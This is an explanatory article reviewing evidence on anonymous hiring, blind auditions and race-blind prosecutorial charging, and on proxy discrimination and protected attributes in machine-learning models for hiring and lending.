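In Gothenburg, some districts of the city administration used anonymous applications from 2004 to 2006, while another district kept using standard ones. Women and immigrants got fairer access to interviews under anonymous applications. Women also received more job offers, but immigrants didn't. Recruiters may have discriminated against immigrants after meeting them, or there may have been too few job offers to reveal a gain.

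In Germany, eight public and private organisations volunteered to use anonymous applications for a year from November 2010. Minority candidates gained where recruiters had previously discriminated against them, lost where recruiters had favoured them, and were unaffected where recruiters had treated everyone equally. In a small experiment with applications for postdoctoral jobs in economics, anonymity removed an advantage for women. The employer had been trying to recruit more of them, and anonymity lowered their chances of an interview.

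The method of hiding identity also affects the outcome. *The effects of and support for anonymous job application procedures* (2023) covers a trial by the city of The Hague in 2016 and 2017. When staff removed personal details from applications by hand, managers were 1.72 times as likely to invite a majority applicant as a minority one. When applicants filled in a standard anonymous form, the ratio was 1.29. For the largest non-Western minority groups, the ratios were 2.35 with removal by hand and 1.20 with the form. Staff can miss some details, and a form also makes applications easier to compare.

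In a trial in The Hague that hid applicants' names, minority applicants were more likely to get an interview than before. Their chances of getting a job also improved, but this improvement was statistically significant only in the first year. The trial compared different years, and unemployment in the region fell from 8.7 percent in 2015 to 6.3 percent in 2017, which may itself have reduced discrimination.

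In the newest trial in Rinne's review, the city of Helsinki made applications for 13 job titles anonymous from February to December 2020. Managers saw a summary of each applicant's degrees and experience and a letter explaining why the applicant wanted the job, but not the applicant's name, address, age, language skills or place of study. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023), a difference-in-differences comparison with the city's other job titles suggests that the policy closed the hiring gap between applicants with foreign and Finnish names. People hired anonymously stayed as long and earned as much as those hired in the usual way.

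However, only 62 people got jobs through the trial, and about 7 percent of the city's applicants had foreign names, so the hiring result probably depends on a handful of people. The promise of anonymity also attracted more applicants, mostly women, and the share with foreign names fell. Accounting for this, Kanninen and colleagues estimate that the city hired more people with foreign names overall, but the increase is not statistically significant.

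Two differences could explain why Helsinki had a better result than France. First, managers in Helsinki had no choice about anonymity during the trial. Once the city made it optional, some kinds of managers were more likely than others to use it, though we can't tell from the data whether these were the managers who discriminated least. Second, the summaries gave the length of each applicant's experience but not the dates, so managers couldn't see gaps in anyone's work history. If French recruiters had been excusing gaps for candidates they knew to be from a minority, hiding the gaps along with the names might have prevented much of the harm.

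### Auditions behind a screen

Orchestra auditions seem ideal for anonymity, because a jury that can't see a musician can still hear the playing. Orchestras, starting with the Boston Symphony, began using screens in the second half of the twentieth century to stop conductors from choosing their own students and favourites. Some laid carpet so that juries couldn't tell men from women by their footsteps (Flam, 2019, *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*).

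The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse collected orchestras' audition records and published a study of them in 2000. They reported that a screen made a woman 50 percent more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds and several times more likely to win the final. Politicians and speakers at TED conferences repeated these numbers, usually without mentioning the warning in the study's summary that some of the results were not statistically significant.

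Jonatan Pallesen went through the study's tables in a blog post, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. In the raw figures, women did worse relative to men in blind auditions than in open ones. But screens may have encouraged less accomplished women to apply, which could make this comparison misleading. Goldin and Rouse therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. Among them, women did better behind the screen in the preliminary and final rounds, but worse in the semifinals.

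These comparisons involve few people, and the results vary widely. Pallesen counts at least eight tests in the main statistical analysis. One was significant, with a p-value of 0.042, which rises to about 0.33 after correcting for eight tests. Goldin and Rouse estimated that women were about 5 percentage points more likely than men to be hired in a completely blind audition, but the difference was not significant. The advantage disappeared if the audition included a semifinal. Across all auditions it was about 1 point, with a large standard error.

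The statistician Andrew Gelman also complained that he couldn't work out how Goldin and Rouse got the 50 percent figure. Goldin told Flam that it came from the musicians who took part in both kinds of audition, and applied only to certain rounds.

Pallesen is right that the study doesn't establish that screens help women. His correction for eight tests is strict if the preliminary rounds were the main interest from the start, but the worse results in the semifinals would still need explaining. Chance is a plausible explanation for them, and equally for the gains in the other rounds. The study also doesn't show that screens have no effect, because its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. The claim that screens greatly increased the hiring of women should be dropped. There is still a case for using screens to prevent favouritism, because a jury that can't see who is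 playing will find it hard to favour a friend.

Flam mentions a similar change in how astronomers get time on the Hubble Space Telescope. After the organisers removed names from proposals, women became more likely than men to win approval, for the first time in 18 years of records. Researchers from less well-known institutions also got more time. This is encouraging, but comparing the years before and after can't rule out other causes, such as a change in who applied.

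### Hiding race from prosecutors

US prosecutors often decide whether to charge a suspect based largely on a police report. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes software that removes signs of race from these reports, and a trial of it in the district attorney's office of a large US county.

The software removes explicit mentions of race, descriptions such as hair and eye colour, people's names, and places. It also removes officers' names, because prosecutors may remember which neighbourhood an officer works in. It finds streets and neighbourhoods by searching for names from a list, but treats a word as a street only if a number comes before it or a word such as "road" follows it. It uses other rules to delete "black" when the word describes a man but keep it when it describes a jacket. A program that recognises names finds people missing from the report's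 list of those involved.

The software replaces each deletion with a label, such as "Victim 1" or "hair color", so the prosecutor can still follow who did what. In a check of 30 reports, it caught 97 percent of what a researcher thought it should remove, and 93 percent of its deletions were correct.

The prosecutor makes a preliminary decision from the redacted report and some basic facts, including the suspect's age and sex and the proposed charges. A day or two later, the same prosecutor sees the full file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. A prosecutor who changes the decision has to explain why in writing.

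To measure how much information about race remained, a member of the research team and several statistical models guessed which cases involved a black suspect. The table gives the results as an AUC, the chance of correctly ranking a random case with a black suspect above a random case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Who guessed, and from what | AUC |
| --- | --- |
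| Model, alleged crime only | 0.63 |
| Researcher, redacted report, one case at a time | 0.65 |
| Researcher, redacted report, comparing two cases | 0.70 |
| Model, redacted report | 0.75 |
| Model, full file except the suspect's race | 0.92 |

A prosecutor has to know the alleged crime, so 0.63 is about the lowest score that redaction could achieve. The researcher scored only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Computational Policy Lab's *Blind Charging*, a page by the software's developers, therefore describes the redaction as close to the theoretical limit. That description is fair for the human reader but too generous for the model, which clearly found further clues in the redacted text or the basic facts. A prosecutor who has read thousands of local reports may also notice more than one researcher who practised on 15. Such leaks are a greater worry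 when a language model is the reader, and some employers now use language models to read CVs.

Redaction had no clear effect on decisions. Prosecutors charged 57 percent of the roughly 400 cases that they first reviewed without seeing the suspect's race, and 52 percent of the others. With redaction, the charging rate was lower for black suspects (52 percent, compared with 56 percent without it) but higher for white suspects (55 percent, compared with 49) and Hispanic suspects (68 percent, compared with 51). The large increase for Hispanic suspects is the opposite of what reformers would hope for. But prosecutors could choose whether to do the redacted review, so the two sets of cases may have differed. After adjustment for the type of crime, the prosecutor and other factors, none of the differences was statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out sizeable effects.

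Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had expected little change because they had found no significant racial difference in this office's earlier charging decisions after similar adjustments. The second review also limits what redaction can do. By the researchers' figures, prosecutors reversed about 35 percent of their preliminary decisions after seeing the full file. Many of the reversals must have had good reasons, such as new evidence, but prosecutors could also see race when they made them.

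California has since made race-blind charging compulsory. Its law took effect in January 2025, according to the legal news service Law360, and uses the same two-stage review. Guidelines from the California Attorney General's Office (2024) require prosecutors to base the initial decision entirely on redacted information. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) have registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, to measure the effects. The trial is to include up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California, according to Arnold Ventures' *Blind Justice RCT*.

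### What separates the cases

Whether anonymity helps candidates depends largely on how evaluators treated people before it was introduced. Rinne advises employers to find out, before making applications anonymous, whether their recruiters discriminate against minority candidates, favour them or treat them equally. One way is to give some recruiters applications with names and others the same applications without them. The Australian government ran a similar test in 2016. It asked public servants in 14 organisations to draw up shortlists from hypothetical applications and randomly chose who saw the names. An office that already treats people equally has little to gain from anonymity, which may be why redaction changed so little in the charging trial.

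Whether candidates gain also depends on the quality of the remaining evidence. A musician's playing at an audition is a sample of the job itself. A CV partly reflects the opportunities someone has had, and recruiters may judge a disadvantaged candidate more accurately if they know about the disadvantage. A police report has a different weakness, because the officer who wrote it saw the suspect. If the officer described a black suspect's behaviour as more threatening than the same behaviour by a white suspect, removing the word "black" leaves that description in place.

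Finally, the information left in an application, or human error, can reveal who someone is. Maternity leave on a CV suggests a woman, and fluency in a particular foreign language may suggest an immigrant. Even in Helsinki, mistakes partly revealed applicants' identities in four recruitments, according to the European Commission's *Helsinki pilot project anonymous recruitment*.

Removing more clues makes guessing harder but can leave decision makers too little to judge by. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that software could hide race perfectly by deleting every word of a police report, but the prosecutor would then have nothing to base a decision on. Helsinki removed schools, language skills and job dates as well as names, and its managers still hired people who stayed as long and earned as much as those hired before. The city seems to have hidden little that managers needed for those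 jobs.

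## Why does a model that is not given race or sex still treat groups differently?

A model that is not given race or sex can still give groups different scores, for two reasons. Its other inputs may partly reveal who belongs to which group, which lets the model reproduce a bias in the training data. Or an input such as experience may itself predict the outcome and be less common in one group. It is often impossible to tell from the scores alone which reason applies.

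Computer scientists have criticised fairness through unawareness, the practice of leaving protected attributes out of a model, since at least 2008. That year, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed in *Discrimination-aware data mining* that removing these attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when someone has background knowledge that links the remaining data to them. They used this idea to give a precise account of redlining, the practice of refusing services to neighbourhoods because of who lives there. A rule that rejects applicants from one zip code doesn't mention race, but census data on that zip code may show that the rule mostly rejects applicants of one race.

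The labels, or recorded outcomes, that a model learns to predict can come from biased decisions, for example by people who discriminated by sex or race. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer addressed this problem in a 2010 paper, whose abstract appears in TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). They modified a simple type of classifier to make its predictions independent of the sensitive attribute. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) cites them for the term "blindness", another name for withholding the sensitive attribute, and notes that few researchers now favour the practice.

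### How an old bias reaches new scores

Suppose an employer has ratings of past applicants from two groups, A and B. The groups are equal in size and equally able, but past raters marked everyone in B down by 10 points. The employer trains a linear model to predict the ratings without including each applicant's group as a feature. The model does include attendance at a certain college, which is unrelated to ability. Eighty percent of group B went there, compared with 20 percent of group A.

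Of the people who attended the college, 80 percent are from B, so their average rating is 8 points too low. Of everyone else, 20 percent are from B, so their average rating is 2 points too low. To match the old ratings as closely as possible, the model gives the college a weight of −6. Its predictions are on average 6.8 points too low for B and 3.2 points too low for A, a gap of 3.6 points between equally able groups.

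Leaving out the group has removed almost two thirds of the original gap. But the model also penalises the fifth of A who went to the college as much as it penalises their classmates from B. The fifth of B who didn't go there largely avoid the penalty.

No one has to intend this. Unlike the restaurant manager in the ban-the-box example, who guessed an applicant's race and acted on the guess, the software never estimates anyone's group. It only finds the weight that best fits the old ratings, and that weight reflects part of the raters' bias.

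Giving the model more proxies restores more of the gap. The table assumes that, within each group, each proxy is as common as the college and the proxies are independent.

| Number of proxies | Weight on each | Gap between the groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| 20 | −0.8 | 9.2 |

Each weight gets smaller as the gap approaches the original 10 points, so an auditor who checked the weights one by one would find the model with twenty proxies the least worrying of the four.

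In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel prove more generally that if the bias in the labels depends only on the group, it passes into the predictions in proportion to how well the inputs reveal the group. They tested this on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They converted the CVs, essays, transcripts and letters into lists of numbers representing the text, left out the gender field, and trained a model to predict the altered scores.

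To measure the bias, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the model's predictions for the two. The predictions reproduced about 91 percent of the advantage they had added for men. At the largest bias, the top-ranked fifth of applicants included almost no women, and that group's average true score had fallen.

The strength of the proxies matters as much in other data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in seven datasets before training. They trained the models without the protected attribute and tested them on unaltered data. They measured how much less often people in the disadvantaged group got a good prediction when they deserved one.

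In one set of US census data, the other features predict a person's sex very well, with an AUC of 0.93. When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled all the women's high incomes as low, the gap between men and women rose from 8 to 55 percentage points. In another set, on employment, the features predict race much less well, with an AUC of 0.68. The same kind of relabelling raised the gap only from 5 to 9 points, but predictions for the advantaged group also got worse. If the proxies are weak, the model spreads the penalty over both groups, as happened to the fifth of A in the example.

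The best-known real case is a hiring model that Amazon developed internally and later scrapped. Isley and colleagues, citing a 2018 Reuters report, say it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", apparently because of bias in the company's past hiring. The word is a much stronger proxy than the college in the example, since few men would have reason to put it on a CV. It is also much easier to spot than subtler clues in an applicant's writing.

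### When is a feature more than a proxy?

Suppose instead that the old ratings were fair, and the college is replaced by a training course that improves performance by 6 points. In B, 80 percent of applicants haven't taken the course, compared with 20 percent in A. A model trained on these ratings gives a weight of −6 to not having taken the course, and the gap between the groups is 3.6 points. Both numbers are the same as before, but they now reflect a real difference in performance.

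Adding the group to the model separates the two cases. In the first, membership of B gets a weight of −10 and the college gets zero, because the college was only a stand-in for the group. In the second, the course keeps its weight of −6 and the group gets zero. Tschantz describes this comparison as a test for omitted variable bias, the distortion that occurs when a model lacks a variable that matters.

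The test works less well if the feature and the protected attribute predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting linear models, then splits the weight between them. When the auditor adds the attribute, the feature's weight falls by half, which makes the feature look like a proxy. If the auditor had started with the attribute and added the feature, the attribute would have looked like the proxy. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which one is the proxy.

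Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination depends on the same distinction. It covers the men's clothing store in the earlier insurance example, which was useful only because it revealed the customer's sex. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that the definition doesn't cover.

They imagine a model that screens job applicants by the vocabulary in their letters. Suppose education improves people's vocabulary and tends to make them less religious. The model will then disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would help it predict qualifications even if it knew everyone's religion. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this is an ordinary case of disparate impact.

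Many features that help predict an outcome also carry information about race or sex. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a hiring dataset in which experience was the only feature left after they removed gender. Experience had a correlation of 0.49 with being hired. But women in the data tended to have less experience, so a simple classifier could use it to predict gender with a weighted accuracy of 66 percent. Deleting the gender column therefore leaves some information about gender in the data, and deleting experience too would remove information that helps predict hiring.

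Isley and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by replacing the full text of the applications with 396 measures that admissions officers considered important, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. The difference between the male and female versions of an application almost disappeared. Judged by the original scores, this model also picked stronger applicants than the full-text model.

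Even relevant measures can carry some bias, though. If women are more likely to have worked in public service, a model trained on ratings biased against women will undervalue public service. Comparing male and female versions of an application won't reveal this, because both versions list the same jobs.

### One feature or several together

Weerts and colleagues call a single feature that reveals the group a simple proxy, and a set of features that reveal it only in combination a complex proxy. They describe a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance at the school may indicate little about an applicant's sex, since many women have now graduated from it, and age may indicate little too. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. A reviewer who considers the two features separately could reasonably approve both.

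Other combinations are less obvious. Tschantz points out that the language a family speaks at home is much better evidence of whether they are immigrants if you also know which country they live in. Precise location data can also be very revealing. Some advertising systems can locate a phone to the nearest metre, which is enough to tell which bathroom someone used or where they worship.

Deleting a single feature therefore does little to narrow the gap. In the earlier example with ten proxies, removing any one of them lowers the gap only from 8.5 to 8.4 points, because the model shifts weight to the other nine. An auditor who removed each feature in turn, restoring it before removing the next, would conclude that none of the features mattered.

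Ceccon and colleagues had more success by deleting features cumulatively. They removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, trained a new classifier to predict the attribute from the remaining features, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. Biased labels did less and less harm as the remaining features revealed less about the group. Because each classifier uses all the remaining features, the procedure accounts for what they reveal in combination. But it can delete much of the information that made the model useful.

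### Why correlation is a poor detector

The simplest way to look for proxies is to measure how strongly each feature is associated with the protected attribute. But this measure averages over everyone, so it can be low even when some values of a feature almost always reveal the attribute. Weerts and colleagues show this in the census data that Ceccon and colleagues used for their income experiment. They measured association with mutual information, scaled from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for interchangeable ones. Relationship to the head of the household scores only 0.27 as a proxy for sex, yet the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. The score is low because other categories, such as "not in family", contain many people of both sexes.

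How strongly a feature is correlated with race also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it isn't clear which population's correlation should count.

An auditor can find more proxies by training a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, ideally a model of the same type as the one being audited. This reveals combinations of features and irregular patterns that a correlation misses. But searching through many features, combinations and subgroups also produces false alarms. For example, all 23 people from Laos in the census data are in the category for Asians and Pacific Islanders, but 23 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

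A feature that could reveal the group may have no effect on the predictions. Weerts and colleagues, following Tschantz, distinguish proxy capacity (how well a feature can reconstruct the attribute) from proxy use (whether the feature affects the model's output). An auditor can test whether a model uses a simple proxy by changing the feature and running the model again. Deleting "women's" from a CV and comparing the scores would probably have exposed Amazon's problem. It is much harder to make a version of a CV that differs only in how masculine its writing style is.

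### Causal definitions of proxy discrimination

Several researchers have tried to define proxy discrimination in terms of cause and effect. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues treat a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute may be one of its causes. A model then discriminates by proxy if changing that feature would change the prediction, either directly or by changing other features. Tschantz gives a counterexample. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might, as Walmart reportedly did, ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, but neither causes the other. The definition would therefore exclude this willingness, though most people would call it a proxy for healthcare costs.

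In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look inside the model instead. They define a program as using a proxy if some intermediate step in it is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. To show why looking inside is necessary, they give the example of a bank that hides its use of a proxy by approving people in mostly white zip codes if they are keen to borrow, and people in mostly black zip codes if they are *not* keen.

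If half the applicants in each group are keen to take the loan, the bank approves half of each group, and a comparison of approval rates by race shows no difference. But the black applicants it approves are the ones least likely to take the loan. An auditor using Datta and colleagues' method would find the step that sorts zip codes by race, but would need the program itself, not just its decisions, and data on the applicants' race.

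Their definition also requires the proxy and the protected attribute to predict each other. A gym locker's number reveals a member's sex if the locker rooms are segregated by sex, but a member's sex doesn't reveal the locker number. So under this definition the choice of locker room is a proxy for sex, but the locker number is not. Without this requirement, almost any model with many inputs would count as using a proxy, because the inputs together usually predict the protected attribute. Someone still has to judge which uses of proxies are acceptable, and Datta and colleagues leave that to people outside the program.

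Tschantz doubts that any single definition of proxy discrimination will work. A precise rule against proxies would either cover only a narrow set of cases or forbid nearly all classification, since most useful features correlate at least weakly with race or sex. Tschantz also finds that researchers generally treat intent as making proxy discrimination worse, but not as a requirement for it.

Courts in the European Union do have to decide when using a proxy counts as direct discrimination, because EU law on direct discrimination requires no intent and rarely allows a company to justify it. They ask whether a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues argue that this amounts to asking whether the criterion would still have applied to the person if they did not have the characteristic. Penalising husbands would almost certainly count as direct discrimination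 under this test. Penalising people from a certain country might not, since the EU's highest court has held that a country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

### Testing for the most revealing values

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Sharma proposed a test that looks for the values of a feature that reveal the most. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

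The test divides a feature's values into ranges, for example ten ranges with equal numbers of people, and finds the share of a protected group in each. It flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold:

highest share of the group in any range ≥ T, where T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and k is the strength of evidence the lender requires. At k = 19, the test flags a range of values only if that range is at least 19 times as common among group members as among everyone else. T is then 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for a group that makes up 3 percent. If the lender instead used a fixed threshold of 95 percent, it would need evidence about 32 times as strong to flag a proxy for the smaller group as for the larger group.

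In simulated data, Sharma created a feature with one narrow range in which nearly everyone belonged to the group. The test statistic reached 0.91, while the ordinary correlation stayed at 0.02. In the census data that Weerts and colleagues examined, the test identified "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex.

Lenders usually delete a feature that they identify as a proxy. Sharma suggests adjusting it instead. A long credit history shows that a borrower is not young, but a lender could cap the recorded length so that it no longer reveals age and still helps to predict repayment. The general method adds a correction to each person's value:

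adjusted feature = original feature + correction calculated from the person's other features

A program learns the correction by minimising the highest group share in any range, plus a penalty for large corrections. It needs data on the protected group during training, but not when the lender scores applicants.

Sharma tried this on a model that predicts which Californians earn more than $50,000. At k = 3, the test flagged education, because people whose race was recorded as "some other race" made up 12 percent of the population but at least 29 percent of those who hadn't finished high school. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment reduced the highest share to 16 percent and kept about three quarters of education's contribution to accuracy.

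This example also shows a weakness of the test. Education itself plausibly affects income, so using it may not be proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The test deliberately ignores what the model is predicting. This lets a lender apply one standard to every feature, but people must still decide which flagged features are legitimate. Sharma notes that lenders consider credit scores acceptable even though the scores differ between racial groups.

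Lenders also seldom know applicants' race, so to check whether their models use proxies for it, they often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are proxies too. Errors in these estimates make ranges that reveal race look less revealing than they are, and Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to compensate. The correction fails if the feature being tested is zip code, because the estimate of race already depends on it.

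The test's results depend heavily on the choice of k. The college in the earlier example is four times as common in B as in A, so 80 percent of the people who went there are from B. The test flags it at k = 3, where the threshold is 75 percent, but not at k = 19. If there were ten features like it, all ten would pass at k = 19, and the model would still reproduce 8.5 of the original 10 points.

Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only simple proxies, and relies on disparate impact checks for combinations of variables. The CFPB's April 2026 rule has made those checks largely voluntary for American lenders at the federal level.

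## Is a model fairer with the protected attribute or without it?

Adding a protected attribute to a model raises a group's scores if its recorded outcomes are better than its other features suggest, and lowers them if the outcomes are worse. Adding sex therefore tends to raise women's scores in models that predict who will repay a loan, and to lower them in models that predict who earns a high income. Whether this makes the model fairer depends on how far we can trust the recorded outcomes and on what we want to equalise.

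Researchers call a model "aware" if it receives the protected attribute and "blind" or "unaware" if it doesn't.

### When a feature means different things in different groups

*Hidden Bias*, an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group, uses simulated data to argue for giving the model the protected attribute. In the simulation, a college predicts applicants' future grades from an alumni interviewer's recommendation. The interviewer is quite accurate but biased against students from low-income families. Once students are in college, family income does not affect their grades.

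A blind model can predict different grades for students who will earn the same one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the two income groups are equally large, and grades in both average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The interviewer's ratings predict high-income students' grades exactly but are 0.4 too low for every low-income student. For two students who will both earn a 3.0, the best linear model that uses only the rating predicts 2.84 for the low-income student and 3.16 for the high-income one. If the model also receives family income, it adds 0.4 to low-income students' ratings and predicts both grades correctly.

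The same article describes the reverse case, in which the inputs are fair but the outcomes are not. A sexist college culture used to lower women's grades. The culture has since improved, but a model trained on the old grades still predicts lower grades for women, so giving it gender as an input does harm. The same was true in the earlier example of biased raters, where an aware model reproduced the whole bias and a blind one only part of it.

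### Two studies of loans

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated how different laws would affect women who apply for loans. They trained models on public data from an online lender with more than 300,000 borrowers. In one simulation the lender could collect and use gender, as in Singapore. In another it could collect gender but not use it in the models that decide individual loans, as in the European Union. In a third it could do neither, as in the United States.

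Barring gender data increased discrimination against women nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, written by one of the researchers. Smith School of Business's *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, using gender would have cut women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged.

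This is because women tend to repay better than men with the same work experience, but have less experience on average. Suppose that among applicants with three years of experience, 12 percent of men and 6 percent of women would default, and the lender accepts a risk of up to 10 percent. According to INSEAD, about 80 percent of past borrowers worldwide are men. With that mix, a model that doesn't use gender estimates a 10.8 percent risk for each of these applicants, so the lender rejects them all, including the women, whose 6 percent risk is within its limit.

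Kelley and colleagues measured discrimination by comparing the share of approvals that were correct for women and for men, but this measure has a weakness. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender may be holding women to a higher standard, but the same gap can appear under a single standard. For example, if a lender approves everyone with a risk of default below 10 percent, and one group contains many people with a risk of 1 percent, approved borrowers in that group will repay more often. The direction of the result is therefore more convincing than the figure of 2.8.

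In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing profits. They audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online lender made in 2019 without using race or gender. If interest rates accurately reflect risk, loans to every group should earn about the same return after defaults. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, so women paid too much relative to their risk. Loans to black borrowers earned 7.7 percent, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so black borrowers paid too little relative to theirs.

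The lender withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own blind model from the same inputs. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and substantially underestimated black borrowers' risk. Adding estimates of race and gender corrected both errors. The table shows, in percentage points, how approval and interest rates would change under the aware model.

| Group | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
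| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | +1.5 | little change |
| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Black applicants | −3 | +0.8 |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | +1 | little change |

The audit covers one lender, and its race and gender estimates come from a method based largely on names. But the lender's own records are consistent with the audit's findings. At any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers.

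So adding sex and race to the model would help women and hurt black applicants. Someone who thinks equally risky borrowers should pay equal prices has a reason to include both attributes, while someone who wants to narrow the racial gap in access to credit has a reason to leave race out.

### When does banning the attribute make every regulator worse off?

Liang, Lu and Mu (2023), in *Algorithm Design*, analyse this choice for every regulator who prefers lower error in each of two groups and a smaller gap between them, however the regulator weighs the two goals. They measure error separately for each group, for example as the share of wrong decisions.

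The answer depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced, meaning that the best decision rule for either group makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. For example, a lender might consider how often borrowers change address. High-income people may move often because they find better jobs, and low-income people because landlords evict them. Suppose half of each group moves often. Among high-income borrowers, 80 percent of frequent movers repay and 20 percent of the others do, while among low-income borrowers the figures are reversed. Approving only frequent movers gives an error rate of 20 percent for high-income borrowers and 80 percent for low-income ones, and approving only the others reverses these rates. If the groups are the same size, a lender that doesn't know which group borrowers belong to can do no better than guess. If it also knows their income group, its error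 rate is 20 percent for both groups.

Inputs are group-skewed if one group has a higher error rate than the other even under the rule that suits it best. A test that is correct for 75 percent of one group and 67 percent of the other is group-skewed, because following the test is the best rule for both groups and the second group still has the higher error rate.

Liang and colleagues prove that if the inputs are strictly group-balanced, excluding group identity makes every such regulator worse off, because including it allows a better outcome than any the regulator could bring about without it. If the inputs are group-skewed, some regulators lose nothing by excluding it.

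The theorem assumes that the regulator controls only the inputs, while someone else, such as a bank or a hospital, chooses the algorithm and cares only about accuracy. The regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it, and can do so differently for each group. The theorem therefore compares the best the regulator can achieve using group identity with the best it can achieve without it. It does not show that the regulator should simply give the bank the attribute. Liang and colleagues point out that a regulator may prefer the bank to have every input except group identity rather than every input including it.

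A second theorem covers bans on other inputs. Suppose a test is always right about Red applicants but right about only 60 percent of Blue ones, and there is no other information. Without the test, decisions are wrong half the time for both groups. With it, the error rate is zero for Red and 40 percent for Blue. Both groups gain, but a regulator who cares mainly about the gap would ban the test. If the regulator can use group identity, it can instead add noise to the Red scores until they are also right only 60 percent of the time. Both groups then have a 40 percent error rate, which is better than under a ban.

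More generally, once group identity is available, banning another input hurts every regulator, as long as that input would change the best decision for some people in the worse-off group. Liang and colleagues conclude that a university that may not consider race has more reason to drop test scores. The US Supreme Court has since barred colleges from considering race in admissions. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops statistical tests that a policymaker with only a limited sample of data can use to assess whether excluding an input is optimal.

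### Similar accuracy with smaller gaps

Leaving out the attribute often reduces accuracy very little. Suppose that 51 percent of men and 47 percent of women with a certain degree earn more than $50,000, and a model predicts whichever outcome is more likely. An aware model predicts a high income for every man and a low one for every woman, which turns a 4-point difference in the data into a 100-point difference in the predictions. If there are as many women as men, the model is right 52 percent of the time. A blind model predicts a low income for everyone and is right 51 percent of the time.

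In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) argue that such cases are common. Model multiplicity means that many models can fit the same data about equally well, so developers can often choose one with smaller gaps between groups. Most of this choice is over predictions for people whose chances are close to the cutoff, because changing those predictions hardly affects accuracy.

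They are especially wary of aware logistic regression, which uses the protected attribute to help predict yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual form, it adjusts for group membership by adding the same amount to the log-odds of everyone in a group. An adjustment that raises a probability from 90 to 95 percent also raises one from 50 to 68 percent. The model can therefore turn a modest gap between groups among people with very good chances into a large gap near the cutoff, where it changes the most decisions.

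Höltgen and Oliver show this with census data from New York, predicting who earns at least $50,000 from education alone (the blind model) or from education and sex (the aware model). The aware model predicted a high income for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they had a master's. It predicted a high income for 48 percent of men and 21 percent of women. The blind model did so for 39 percent of men and 45 percent of women, because more of the women had advanced degrees. The aware model was right 70.0 percent of the time and the blind model 69.9 percent.

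They then compared aware and blind models on two large US census datasets and one Swiss dataset on unemployed people, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method. Leaving out the protected attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 percent, and typically reduced the gap in positive predictions by 15 to 80 percent. In the US data, the gap by race fell by around 20 percent. In the full income data, the share of men with high incomes was 15 percentage points higher than the share of women, and the aware logistic regression predicted a far larger gap.

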